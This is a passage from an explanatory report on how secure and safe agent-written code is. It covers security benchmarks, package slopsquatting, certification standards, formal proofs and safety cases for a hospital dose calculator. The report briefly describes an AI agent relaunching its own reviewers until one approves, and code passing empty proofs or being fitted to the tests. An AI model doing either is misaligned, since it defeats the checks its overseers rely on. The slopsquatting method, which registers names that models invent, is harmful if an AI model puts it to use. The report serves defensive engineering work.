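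Six agents produced working code for 73.6 to 91.3 percent of the 450 tasks. The code was also secure for only 16.4 to 25.1 percent of them, with Claude Fable 5 performing best.

In one task, Kimi K3 had to write a service that imports uploaded archives. It wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a fault with corrupt archives. The service passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. It read the uploaded files with a tool that creates any kind of object a file names, which can let an attacker take control of the server. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe version of the same tool.

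The agents did best when preventing a weakness depended only on the code they were working on. On memory-safety tasks, where a program might have to check that a list has a tenth item before reading it, 34.3 percent of attempts produced code that worked and was secure. The rate was 18.3 percent for access control, the problem with the doses page, and 0.7 percent, or one attempt in 144, for information exposure, where a program reveals data it should withhold. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents secure code as a side effect of writing it well, and rarely account for how people will use or attack it.

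An agent should fail the doses page task if it lets strangers read children's records, even if nobody stated that rule, because no hospital should have to explain it. It is reasonable to call unstated rules unfair in some other tasks, such as those in which the program has to refuse to contact certain network addresses, just as it is with hidden tests that demand unstated details.

SusVibes, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, has 186 feature requests from Python projects, each for a feature that a human programmer had first written with a security flaw. An agent based on Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code most often, on 57 percent of the tasks, but only 11.8 percent of its solutions were also secure. *BaxBench* (2025), which covers the server side of web applications, also found that the leading models of early 2025 rarely wrote code that was both correct and secure.

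Newer models do better on Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, which runs an extended version of SusVibes with a prompt that asks for good security practice. Of the 21 combinations of agent and model that the company tested between February and May 2026, the best scored 24 percent for code that both worked and was secure. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 37.4 percent (Compagna, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, 2026) and GPT-6 Astra 34.1 percent (Compagna, *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, 2026). Endor Labs sells security tools, so it benefits from low scores.

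These scores exclude solutions that the company judged the model had copied or remembered from the published fix. Including them would have raised Claude Opus 5's score from 32.4 to 46.4 percent. The lower score is the better guide for new software, which has no published fix to copy or remember.

A smaller experiment had a very different result. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 attempted 48 other tasks five times each, and 86.7 percent of its programs both worked and were secure. The last column of the table gives the share of working programs that failed the security tests, calculated from the other two columns.

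| Tasks | Model | Working (%) | Working and secure (%) | Insecure among working (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0 | 11.8 | 79 |
| SusVibes, Endor Labs' version | Claude Opus 5 | 73.7 | 32.4 | 56 |
| SusVibes, Endor Labs' version | GPT-6 Astra | 82.1 | 34.1 | 58 |
| SusVibes, Endor Labs' version | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2 | 37.4 | 57 |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1 | 24.7 | 72 |
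| Self-evaluation study | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 94.2 | 86.7 | 8 |

Differences between the models can't fully explain a range as wide as 8 to 79 percent. SusVibes and the Last Secure Code Benchmark consist of tasks on which somebody had already made a security mistake, and Wu and colleagues favoured the harder ones. These results show that a leading agent will more often than not make a security mistake on a task where a programmer has made one before, but not that most agent-written programs are insecure.

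### What a security instruction changes

Wu and colleagues repeated their tasks with an added sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs that were both working and secure rose from 24.7 to 46.2 percent, while its functionality score fell by only 1.5 points. Two other models gained 15 to 17 points on the combined measure, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1.1. Information exposure remained among the lowest-scoring categories even with the added sentence.

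The same kind of instruction did little for Sonnet 5.5 in the self-evaluation study. More of its programs were secure, but fewer worked (88.8 percent, down from 94.2 percent), so the share that were both secure and working rose by only 1.2 points. More detailed hints may not help much either. When Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet exactly which type of flaw to avoid, its score rose from 11.8 to 15.1 percent.

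A reminder to make the code secure is easy to add and worth including, as long as the team reruns the functional tests. But "make it secure" leaves the agent to guess who may see what. An agent can implement an ordinary requirement such as "A parent may open only their own child's record", and a tester can check it.

### Veracode's 56 percent

Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) tests models without an agent's tools. Each of its 80 tasks is a single function with a comment describing the missing code. The function can be completed securely or in a way that introduces one of four known flaws. The 11 models in the summer 2026 edition chose a secure solution 56 percent of the time on average, compared with 55 percent in the first edition. GPT-5.5 scored highest at 68 percent, and Qwen3.7-Max scored lowest at 50 percent.

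Results varied more by type of flaw than by model. Veracode reports a pass rate of 83 percent across all the models it has tested for SQL injection, in which a visitor's text becomes part of a database command. The safe method is the same wherever the text came from, so a model can learn to use it routinely. The pass rate was 15 percent for cross-site scripting, in which a visitor's text runs as code in somebody else's browser. To avoid that flaw, a model has to identify which values come from visitors, which a single function often doesn't show.

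Veracode sells security testing, and it graded the answers with its own scanner. It also designed the tasks to give models opportunities to introduce the four flaws. The report applies the 44 percent failure rate to the roughly half of committed code that it attributes to AI. The test design can't justify this, because most code offers no such opportunity, and in a real project another part of the program may already clean the visitor's text. The figures are more useful for choosing what to check. A team whose page displays text typed by visitors should test for cross-site scripting, whichever model wrote the page.

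### Whether people do better, and how sure they are

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. The study included 47 students and professionals, and the assistant used Codex, an early OpenAI model.

Two newer studies found no clear effect of AI assistants on security. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 44 professional developers each wrote one program with GitHub Copilot, then running on GPT-4o, and one without it. On the harder task, which involved accessing a Gmail account, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of 22 without. But none of the programs, with or without Copilot, was fully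 secure. On the easier task, for example, every developer left out the check that a server's certificate matches its name.

The developers knew that the researchers would assess security, but only two deliberately raised it with Copilot. Developers acknowledged that a program was insecure only 11 times across both tasks. Most were confident with or without Copilot, so the assistant can't be the only cause of over-confidence.

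In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had 159 developers build part of a web application with the free version of Gemini, the paid version or no AI. The security of the code didn't differ significantly among the three groups, but more experienced programmers wrote more secure code. The researchers planned the study to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one. The study doesn't cover people who give the whole task to a current AI agent and never read the code.

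Direct comparisons of the security of human and model code contradict one another. *How to Compare the Security of Code* (Egli and Balebako, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement to unequal conditions. In one comparison, a single programmer had written all the human code, and in another, the models and the people had different instructions. SusVibes can't show whether people or models write more secure code, because a person's first attempt at every one of its features was insecure. In an older experiment that Mousavi and colleagues cite, Copilot was given the situations in which programmers had introduced vulnerabilities, and it repeated the mistake about a third of the time. These results give little reason to think that agents write less secure code than the average developer, but agents write far more code, often for people who can't judge it.

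### Packages that do not exist

Most programs use packages, ready-made code that developers download from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Models sometimes name a package that doesn't exist. For example, an agent that needs to convert pounds to kilograms might make up a plausible package name and try to install it. Normally the installation fails, and the agent reads the error and tries something else.

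But anyone with an email address can register an unused package name. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker registers the name the model invented and puts malicious code under it. The installation then succeeds, and the attacker's code can run on the developer's computer. Running the model's code gives a clear warning while the package is missing, but not after the attacker has registered it. *PackMonitor* (2026) points out that attackers can find names to register by questioning popular models and collecting the names that come up often.

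*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Invented packages made up between 3.6 percent (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0 percent (GPT-5.4-mini) of each model's package mentions. When an earlier study put the same questions to models from 2023 and 2024, the rate averaged 5.2 percent for commercial models and 21.7 percent for open ones. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the newer group, had a rate of 4.8 percent, but the best new model was no better than the best of 2024. Agents that look up package names before using them may do better, but the study didn't include any.

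The five models had 104 invented package names in common, so one malicious package could reach the customers of several AI companies. Few attackers seem to have tried this so far. Within about six months, 25 of the 2,282 invented names had been registered, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

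Small models that people run on their own computers can be much easier to mislead. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) reports that they invented packages at rates of 0 to 10 percent on routine requests and 40 to 73 percent on requests designed to provoke inventions. The paper's defence first checks that the package name exists in the registry. This catches ordinary inventions but not one an attacker has registered, so a second step judges the package by its name and registry details. For a small program, it's simpler to give the agent a list of approved packages and have a person look up any other package on the project's official site.

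### Exposed data and models that find the cause

Wu et al. and Zhao et al. both cite reports of agent-written software that stored API keys (the passwords programs use with one another) in readable text or had broken login checks. Attackers had already exploited some of these weaknesses.

Human programmers made a similar mistake in Home Assistant, a home automation program. The program kept an error log that could contain sensitive data, and anyone on the same network could read it without a password. Each part of the program worked as intended, but the developers had published the log as a static file, and the program served static files without checking for a login.

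The feature is now a SusVibes task. Compagna recounts that Claude Fable 5.1 read the code that served static files, noticed that it skipped the login check, and put the log behind a login. No other agent on Endor Labs' leaderboard had solved the task securely. So a strong agent can find this kind of flaw by reading how parts of the code work together, even if most agents still miss it.

Models are also finding flaws in finished software. Endor Labs reports that its tool found one in the online shop system Shopizer. One merchant could delete another's product images because the code never checked who owned them, the same mistake as on the doses page.

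Using a second model may help more with security than it did with ordinary code review. At least one of Wu and colleagues' six agents wrote working and secure code for 44 percent of the tasks, compared with 25.1 percent for the best single agent. But the experiment tested how well agents write code, and a model reviewing code may miss a flaw that it would have avoided when writing it.

Someone still has to identify the secure programs. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, estimates that Fable 5.1's run on the benchmark, which cost about $10 per secure solution, created $7,800 worth of human review, because reviewers must read every patch to find the secure ones. Haynes writes for Endor Labs, which sells tools to reduce that work, but the reasoning applies to any team that merges agents' code.

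### Four checks, in order

Before the agent starts, the team writes down what data the page holds and who may see or change it. For example, a parent may see only their own children's records, a nurse may see only current patients, and nobody may change a dose from the web page. These rules go into the ward's record, so the agent receives them as requirements. The list won't include cases nobody thought of, such as a parent who has lost custody but still has a login, and it doesn't prevent or catch mistakes in the code.

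**Automated tools can scan the code and its packages.** A static analysis tool can flag flaws such as a visitor's text inside a database command. Other tools look for passwords left in the code and compare the packages with lists of known weaknesses. Most scanners would miss the flaw on the doses page, because the same valid line opens records 1041 and 1042, and the scanner has no information about which child belongs to which parent. They also miss a malicious package that nobody has reported yet. Mousavi and colleagues tried a respected scanner on their developers' easier task, found that it missed the relevant flaws, and had two people read every program instead.

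**A tester can check the access rules with two family accounts.** The tester creates two families, A and B, on a copy of the system with invented patients, then logs in as A and uses every function while a tool records the requests the browser sends to the server. The tester then resends those requests as B, as a nurse and without logging in. Only A and the nurse should be able to open family A's record. The requests should include those that change, delete, export or search, even where the page hides the button, because an attacker can send them without it. Thirty kinds of request and four kinds of visitor make 120 checks, which an agent can automate. This test would have caught the flaw on the doses page in minutes. It misses functions the tester never used and flaws unrelated to who is logged in, such as Kimi K3's unsafe import or the password check that leaked usernames through its timing.

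Software with high exposure, such as a public web page with children's medical records, needs a security specialist to read the login and access code and attack a test copy. Specialists can find timing leaks and combinations of small flaws that the other checks miss. But their time is limited, and Egli and Balebako cite research in which the effectiveness of manual review varied widely. Their findings apply only to the version they reviewed. If an agent later rewrites the login, the team needs to repeat the scan and the two-account test, and have the specialist review the new code before parents use it.

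## Checks by field and the safety case

A hospital can't afford a security specialist for every program, so it assigns the specialist to the most exposed pages. Companies that make aircraft, cars and medical devices also match the evidence they require to the risk. Before they write a program, they work out how badly a failure could hurt someone, and the potential harm determines how much evidence they need before release. Their standards are older than coding agents, and most of the requirements are the same whether a person or a model wrote the code.

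### Levels set by the possible harm

The central document in civil aviation is DO-178C. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, guidance from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, says it contains objectives, activities for meeting them, and descriptions of the evidence that a developer has met them. Level A, for software whose failure could bring down an aircraft, has 71 objectives, and someone other than the author must do the verification for 30 of them. Level D, for software whose failure would cause a minor problem, has 26 objectives, two of which require independent verification. Level E, for software that has no effect on safety, has no objectives.

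Other fields have similar scales.

| Field and standard | Levels, from least to most demanding | What sets the level |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation, DO-178C | E, D, C, B, A | The effect of a failure on the aircraft and the people in it |
| Cars, ISO 26262 | QM, then ASIL A to D | How severe the injury could be, how often the situation arises, and whether the driver could avoid harm |
| Industrial equipment, IEC 61508 | SIL 1 to 4 | How much the safety function must reduce the risk |
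| Medical software, IEC 62304 | A, B, C | The injury that a failure could cause |

A is the most demanding level in aviation and the least demanding in medicine. According to a guide from the vendor IntuitionLabs, class A medical software cannot cause injury or poses only a minimal, acceptable risk, class B can cause a non-serious injury, and class C can cause serious injury or death. A dose function that can give an overdose would start in class C.

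These classes may change. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) describes a draft that replaces the three classes with two levels. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, reported in July 2026 that the committee had received almost 1,500 comments on the last draft and was about to issue another. It said the new edition might not be published until 2029, and the current edition applies until then.

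A higher level also requires more thorough tests. Suppose the dose function refuses to give a dose if the weight is blank or more than a month old. At aviation's Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also make the whole condition true in one case and false in another, so the tester could use a blank weight and a recent one. At Level A, they must also show that each part of the condition can change the result by itself, so the tester needs a third case, with a weight that is present but too old.

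These tests have to come from the requirements. If they never reach some line of code, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or nobody asked for the line. Coverage measurement applies to code from any origin. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) describes coverage measurements at Level B on a drone's software, including automatically generated code.

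IEEE 1012, a standard on verification and validation, distinguishes three kinds of independence between the people who build software and the people who check it: technical, managerial and financial. Sion and April adapt them to coding agents:

- **Technical:** the checking agent doesn't see the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests, and may use a different model.
- **Managerial:** the builder can't start, configure or stop the checker.
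- **Incentive**, in place of financial: the checker gains nothing when the builder succeeds.

Many agent setups fail the managerial condition. If the agent that wrote the dose function can keep launching its own reviewers until one approves, the approval is worth very little, even if each reviewer starts with a clean session.

### What changes when a model wrote the code

Developers under these standards must be able to trace every requirement to the code and tests that cover it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. An agent can make code harder to trace back by adding code nobody requested, such as a default weight for a blank field. It can also produce a complete list of links in seconds, but someone has to check them, because a link from "cap of 1 g" to line 12 doesn't establish that line 12 applies the cap correctly.

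The second difficulty is the model's status as a tool. A tool that writes airborne code, such as a compiler, can introduce errors. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains that developers who want to rely on a tool's output without fully verifying it must qualify the tool under a companion document, DO-330. *ESBMC* (2026) lists what this would take for one research tool, which uses formal methods to search programs for errors. Its users would need a specification of what the tool does and where its coverage ends, a verification plan, a process for reporting and resolving anomalies, and controls to ensure everyone uses the qualified version. Each release that changes the tool's capabilities might need to be qualified again.

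A coding model is a far worse candidate for qualification. Nobody can specify in advance what code it will write, the same request can produce different programs, and the vendor may replace it within months. The practical course is to leave the model unqualified and verify everything it produces. If a clean report from an analysis tool replaces human review, the developer has to justify trusting that tool. An AI reviewer would be about as hard to qualify as the coding model.

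An assessor may also ask why the code was written as it was, for example why a function rounds before it applies the cap. A programmer can often remember. An agent's session will have ended by then, and a new session will generate a reason that fits the code, whether or not it was the original reason. The team therefore has to record decisions during the work.

Innolitics' *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* uses the term "dark code" for code that no person has read. It reports that many regulatory consultants consider such code incompatible with clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), because it is opaque, may bring in unverified packages and is detached from the requirements. A team can meet most of these objections by reading the code, checking the packages and keeping the code linked to the requirements. In *AI-Assisted Development*, the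 developer pacharanero similarly advises clinicians who program that accepting unread code is productive for prototypes and personal tools but unsafe for clinical software.

### Rules on AI products and rules on software

Much recent regulatory work on AI concerns products that contain a model, such as a scanner that uses one to flag tumours. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international group of medical device regulators, covers the life cycle of such devices. In a 2026 paper on aviation, EASA explains that such products are hard to assure because their performance depends heavily on training and operational data, and because developers may be unable to derive their behaviour fully from requirements.

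A dose function written by a model has neither problem, because it is about 20 lines of ordinary code that run without a model and always return the same dose for the same weight. It therefore fits the rules on software, not the rules on AI products.

Australia's medical regulator, the TGA (2026), reviewed its rules on medical device software, found them largely appropriate and decided to keep a "technology-agnostic" approach based on risk. This seems to imply that a model-written program would face the same burden of proof as a human-written one that could do the same harm, although the TGA was discussing AI in medical products generally rather than coding agents specifically.

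FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) covers software that medical device makers use in production and quality management, including AI tools, but not the software functions of the devices themselves. If a syringe maker has an agent write a script that inspects finished syringes, the guidance applies to the script and to software that automates the script's testing, which could include an agent. It doesn't apply to a dose calculator that is itself a medical device. The guidance isn't binding, but two of its principles are also useful outside manufacturing: testing alone is often insufficient to establish that software is fit for its intended use, and the burden of validation should be "no more than necessary to address the risk".

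Aviation regulators may accept software developed in unusual ways. In 2021, a joint task force of EASA and the FAA, the European and American regulators, drew up twenty criteria for accepting alternatives to DO-178C. The criteria describe the goals of development assurance, so a manufacturer can argue that a different process reaches the same goals. The criteria predate coding agents, and a manufacturer that relied on agents would still have to make that argument.

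### Coding rules that a tool can check

Standards for critical software usually require a coding standard, which bans constructions that are ambiguous or easy to get wrong. MISRA C++ is a common one. Its 2008 edition has 226 rules, and a static analysis tool can check a program against them.

Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, asked the free versions of five chatbots for code that calculates checksums, which reveal whether data changed in transit. The prompt required full compliance with the MISRA C++ coding rules, but all five programs, which were 52 to 69 lines long, broke them. DeepSeek's program had 13 violations and didn't compile. ChatGPT's had 18 violations, Copilot's 25, Gemini's 32 and Meta AI's 67.

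The counts make the code look worse than it was. Of the 155 violations, 44 broke the same rule, which forbids silently converting signed numbers to unsigned ones. Twelve of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from one line of test data. When Umer quoted a rule that the checksum code itself had broken, ChatGPT corrected the line. The chatbots, which date from the time of GPT-4o, also had one attempt each and no analysis tool. A current agent can run the tool and fix the violations it finds, so MISRA compliance is one of the easier requirements to meet. Compliance is also weak evidence that the program is correct, since a dose function without a cap can satisfy every MISRA rule.

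Kirchner and Knoll (2025) describe such a loop for car software in *Generating Automotive Code*. The generated C++ must compile, pass an analysis that includes MISRA rules, and pass unit tests before it goes into a driving simulator. The model doesn't receive the details of a failed unit test, which makes it harder to fit the code to that test. For data protection, the researchers chose a model small enough to run on their own computers. Other sensitive fields may face the same trade-off, with a weaker model writing the code that needs the most care.

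### What a proof covers

A formal proof can establish that a program meets its specification for every input. For the dose function, the proof is short. Let t be the child's weight in tenths of a kilogram, stored as a whole number, so that 13.7 kg is 137. The ward's rule is

f(t) = min(1000, 10 × ⌊3t/20⌋),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. Rounding down never makes a number larger, so 10 × ⌊3t/20⌋ is at most 1.5t, which is 15 mg per kg. Taking the smaller of that number and 1,000 can only lower it. No child, whatever the weight, gets more than 15 mg per kg or more than 1 g. A proof tool then has to confirm that the code really calculates f.

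The proof doesn't show that the rule is correct. If someone had typed 51 instead of 15 into the ward's record, a tool could still prove that the program follows the record.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied formal proof to larger programs in FORGE, a pipeline for controllers written in Java. It works in a loop:

1. People write the requirements, and Claude Opus 4.8 writes the Java, using only constructions that the later tools can translate.
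2. The tools extract a state machine, which is a model of the controller's modes and of the events that move it from one mode to another.
3. Three programs check the result. Dafny checks each transition against stated conditions, FDR4 looks for states in which the controller gets stuck or loops forever, and Isabelle proves that every state has a way forward and that certain facts always hold.
4. Each failure goes back to the model as a correction, with a pointer to the Java code responsible.

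Another check is for empty proofs. In an early version, some of the statements to prove were just "true", so a program could pass with nothing proved about it.

The researchers tried FORGE on controllers for a ground robot, an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for chemical leaks. The programs had 221 to 618 lines and 23 to 81 requirements. All 15 runs ended with fully verified code after two or three rounds. When the model had a single attempt and no feedback, none of 30 programs passed. In another 15 runs, the model received compiler errors and other early checks but not the results of the three proof programs, and every final version failed at least one of the three.

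The feedback clearly helped the model satisfy the checkers, but it is less clear how many dangerous faults it removed. All ten single-attempt programs for the ground robot contained a name that clashed with a reserved word in the tools, and all ten for the chemical detector failed to compile. One proof failed because the mode for when the robot had finished its work contained no code, which was harmless in the Java program.

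The checkers also examine models that the tools extracted from the Java, and nobody has proved that the extraction preserves the meaning, so a proof may not hold for the program itself. Wei and colleagues describe the output as evidence for an engineer to review. Certification would also require qualified tools, validated requirements, independent verification, version control and a record of the development process. Proofs are now much quicker to obtain, with runs of one to 15 minutes excluding the language model's writing time, but the researchers still had to write each set of requirements by hand.

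### Failures too rare to test for

Aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to be extremely improbable, which usually means fewer than one per billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli argue that testing can't demonstrate such a rate. If software runs for T hours without failing, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/T, by the same reasoning as for 300 passed tests. Showing a rate below one per billion hours would therefore take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand computers running in parallel would need about 342 years, and the test would have to start over after every repair.

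They also examine reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as testers find and fix faults. These models still need far too much testing.

Standards for the highest levels therefore rely on many kinds of evidence about how people built and checked the software. Meeting all 71 objectives is a reason for confidence, but nobody can quantify that confidence. Nobody can test whether meeting them brings the failure rate below one in a billion hours, and experience from aircraft in service comes only after years of flying.

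IEC 62304 doesn't require developers to estimate the probability of failure when they choose a software safety class. Instead, they assume that the software will fail, with a probability of 1, and ask what harm could follow. The Johner Institute notes that manufacturers often overlook the explanation that this assumption serves only to determine the class. The harm depends partly on protections outside the software. If a nurse independently calculates every dose, a child is less likely to be given a wrong dose shown on the screen.

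Butler and Finelli's problem doesn't apply to the dose function, which has few enough inputs to test them all. There are 2,000 weights from 0.1 to 200 kg in steps of 0.1 kg, and 4,400 from 0.1 to 440 lb in steps of 0.1 lb. A computer can try all 6,400 in seconds. The problem still applies to the ward as a whole, where people can mistype weights and misread screens. Showing that fewer than one dose in a million goes wrong there would take three million observed doses without an error, or 41 years at 200 doses a day.

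### A contract before the code and a report after it

Sion and April propose two documents for deciding what to demonstrate and what to conclude from the results. One, the verification contract, is written before any code. For each requirement, it lists guarantees (claims that a test could refute) and the evidence each guarantee needs. A person approves the contract, and the agent that writes the program can't change it afterwards. Its length depends on the number of requirements and risks, so it stays readable even if the agent writes 50,000 lines of code.

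An entry for the dose function might look like this:

- **Requirement:** no single dose exceeds 1 g.
- **Guarantees:** a child of 80 kg gets 1,000 mg, a child of 100 lb gets 680 mg, and no weight in either unit gives more than 1,000 mg.
- **Evidence:** a run over all 6,400 weights, and a copy of the program without the cap that fails at least one test.
- **Open question:** what should happen if the child already had the same medicine at home this morning?

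Open questions stay in the contract until somebody answers them. A model can help find them but will miss some. Sion and April give the example of a service in which users may read only their own documents. The open question is whether an administrator may read them all. None of the testing agents in their experiment raised this question.

After the checks, the assurance report marks each requirement as verified, partially verified, violated or not verified, gives the supporting evidence and lists what the checks did not cover. In the example, the rule on reading documents holds, but a payment that timed out and was retried went through twice, so the report recommends blocking the release. A person makes the final decision. The report has no overall trust score, because nobody has an empirical basis for combining a proof, a thousand test runs and a review into one number.

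Both documents are illustrations. The experiment gave its testing agents the specification directly and produced no contracts or reports. Sion and April acknowledge that finding out whether such a report improves release decisions would require a user study.

### A safety case for the dose function

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a main claim at the top, supported by narrower claims, which are supported by concrete evidence such as test results and reviews. A team with a verification contract already has most of the lower part, and the safety case adds the hazard and the setting.

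The hazard with the dose function is that a child receives an overdose. The main claim is that the function is acceptably safe for calculating single doses of this medicine, on this ward, for children with normal kidney function. Five narrower claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is safe for these children | Two pharmacists check the rate, the cap and the excluded patients against the hospital's medicines reference | Unusual illnesses, and the same ingredient in another medicine |
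| The program follows the rule | All 6,400 weights match a pharmacist's spreadsheet, and a programmer has read every line | A misreading that the spreadsheet and the program share |
| The weight is right | Someone has checked every scale, and the screen asks for confirmation if the weight is unusual for the child's age | A wrong unit that gives a plausible weight, or the weight of another child |
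| Without a usable weight, there is no dose | Tests with blank, zero, negative and outdated weights | Formats that another hospital system might send |
| Staff read the dose correctly | Ten nurses read it from arm's length without a mistake | Night shifts and interruptions |

The first claim needs an expert in the field because testing the program can't check it. The pharmacist should work out doses for a handful of children, including a newborn, a heavy adolescent and a child with kidney disease, before seeing the function's answers, so that they don't influence the pharmacist's own. The last case reveals that the one-line rule doesn't account for kidney disease. The ward could add a rule for such children, but here it excludes them, so the function must take kidney disease as an input and give no dose if it is present.

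The pharmacist can vouch for the rule but usually not for the code. A second pharmacist from the same hospital may rely on the same reference and repeat its mistake. The approval must expire when the reference changes, so it needs a review date.

The next step is to look for counter-arguments, which the field calls defeaters. Yu and colleagues describe two kinds. A rebuttal gives a reason to think a claim is false. For example, a nurse may enter a thin ten-year-old's weight in pounds as kilograms, and the age check won't catch the error if the number is plausible for a heavy ten-year-old. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim. If the agent wrote the formulas in the pharmacist's spreadsheet, then 6,400 matches show only that the software is consistent with the agent's own formulas. The pharmacist can fix this by writing the spreadsheet instead,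 which takes a few minutes.

The safety case for the dose function should fit on two pages, because a short case is easier to challenge. According to Yu and colleagues, the safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, and reviewers of large cases may check the presentation more than the argument. In their experiments, language models from 2024 and 2025 found some real weaknesses in such cases, but also invented problems and made comments too general to use.

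Who signs depends on the country. In England, NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* sets out separate duties for manufacturers of health IT systems and for the organisations that use them. A hospital that has an agent write a dose function for the hospital's own use plausibly has both sets of duties. The manufacturer must manage clinical risk in proportion, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* lists tasks the officer may do, including running hazard workshops, judging whether the evidence shows that each risk has been reduced or accepted, and reviewing the safety case report and hazard log.

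An agent can draft the whole safety case, but it can't take responsibility for any of it, so people have to sign. On the ward, the pharmacist would sign for the rule, the programmer for the program, and the senior nurse for how staff will use it. The clinical safety officer would sign the whole case, including the column of things nobody has verified.

Outside approval doesn't remove that responsibility either. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* describes a process in which a central group reviews the risk plan, safety case report and hazard log before authorising release. NHS Digital's *An overview of the CDS API Implementation Guide Clinical Safety Case Report* states that such approval doesn't transfer any risk to the group that gives it. The manufacturer and the organisation using the software remain responsible.

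Before any of this, the hospital should ask its medical device regulator whether the function counts as a device. Software that calculates a dose for an individual patient often does, and a safety case doesn't replace the legal requirements for devices.

### Whether the evidence is worth its cost

Critics can reasonably object that such demands do more harm than good. A large safety case can take months, and patients go without useful software in the meantime. If the dose function waits half a year for signatures, nurses calculate doses by hand until then, and they make mistakes too. Organisations may also ignore requirements they can't afford. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* reports on a survey of 239 NHS organisations in England, which were using 14,848 digital health technologies. Of those technologies, 70 percent had no documented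 safety assurance and only 17 percent had full assurance.

Those figures could mean that the requirements are more than hospitals can manage, or that hospitals are neglecting work they could do. The figures also count documents, and an undocumented technology isn't necessarily dangerous. Still, they show that a rule doesn't protect anyone if hospitals lack the time or staff to follow it.

The best reply is that the evidence should match the harm, which is the purpose of the levels. In aviation, most of the cost of checking goes to software whose failure could kill everyone on board. For the dose function, suppose that the checks and the two-page case take the staff 20 hours, and that the function saves ten seconds on each of 200 doses a day. The staff would recover those hours in 36 days, not counting any avoided overdoses. If software saves no time and is dangerous when it fails, the same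 calculation would be a reason not to build it.

Agents lower part of the cost because they can write tests, run proofs and draft documents cheaply, but the pharmacist still needs most of the hour. A hospital that wants to save money should cut checks on software that can't hurt anyone before it cuts the pharmacist's time. If a script prints the ward's lunch menu and the menu doesn't list allergens, a glance at the first printout is enough.

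## Releasing in stages and learning from failures

Suppose everyone has signed the safety case for the dose function, including the statement that every scale on the ward shows kilograms. In March one of the scales breaks, and a nurse borrows one from a clinic downstairs that shows pounds. It shows 55 for a thin ten-year-old who weighs 25 kg. The nurse leaves the unit on kilograms as usual, the age check accepts 55 kg as plausible for a heavy child, and the dose comes out at 820 mg instead of 370 mg. The program would still pass all 6,400 of its tests. Nobody could have caught this before release, because the statement about the scales was true then.

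In Microsoft's email outage of 12 and 13 November 2026, production again differed from what the company had assumed, this time on a much larger scale. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) explains that in July the company installed a fix on the gateway servers that handle connections to its email service. The fix could make servers with many processor cores seize up under heavy load. The test lab had less powerful machines and different traffic, so it never exposed the fault, and the fix then ran without trouble for more than three months.

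According to Microsoft's final incident report (2026), the fault appeared when reduced server capacity coincided with extra traffic from Teams and the North American peak. Even together, these conditions were within normal operating limits. As servers froze, the system moved their traffic to healthy ones, which then froze too. In under two hours, more than 80 percent of the servers had stopped responding.

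A team that can't find every such fault in advance can still limit how many people it reaches and for how long.

### Starting with a few users

The safest first step is to run the new program beside the old method. For two weeks, the nurses calculate doses by hand as before, while the function calculates the same doses in the background without displaying them. A pharmacist looks into every difference. At 200 doses a day, that gives 2,800 comparisons using weights typed in by busy people, and no child's dose depends on the function. The trial can't show whether nurses would misread the screen, because they never see it. It also works only for software without side effects, so a payment program would need a dummy bank to avoid charging customers twice.

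After that, a few people start to use the results. Developers often limit access with a feature flag, a setting that turns a function on for chosen users without a new installation. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, recommends using a flag where practical and starting with a small group.

Say the hospital belongs to a group with 100 similar wards, which together give 20,000 doses a day. Starting on one ward exposes only 1 percent of those doses to any fault in the software. The table compares a common fault, which makes one dose in 20 wrong, with a rare fault, which affects one in 10,000.

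| Wards using the function | Doses a day | Wrong doses a day from the common fault | Days for a 95% chance that the rare fault has occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 10 | 150 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 100 | 15 |
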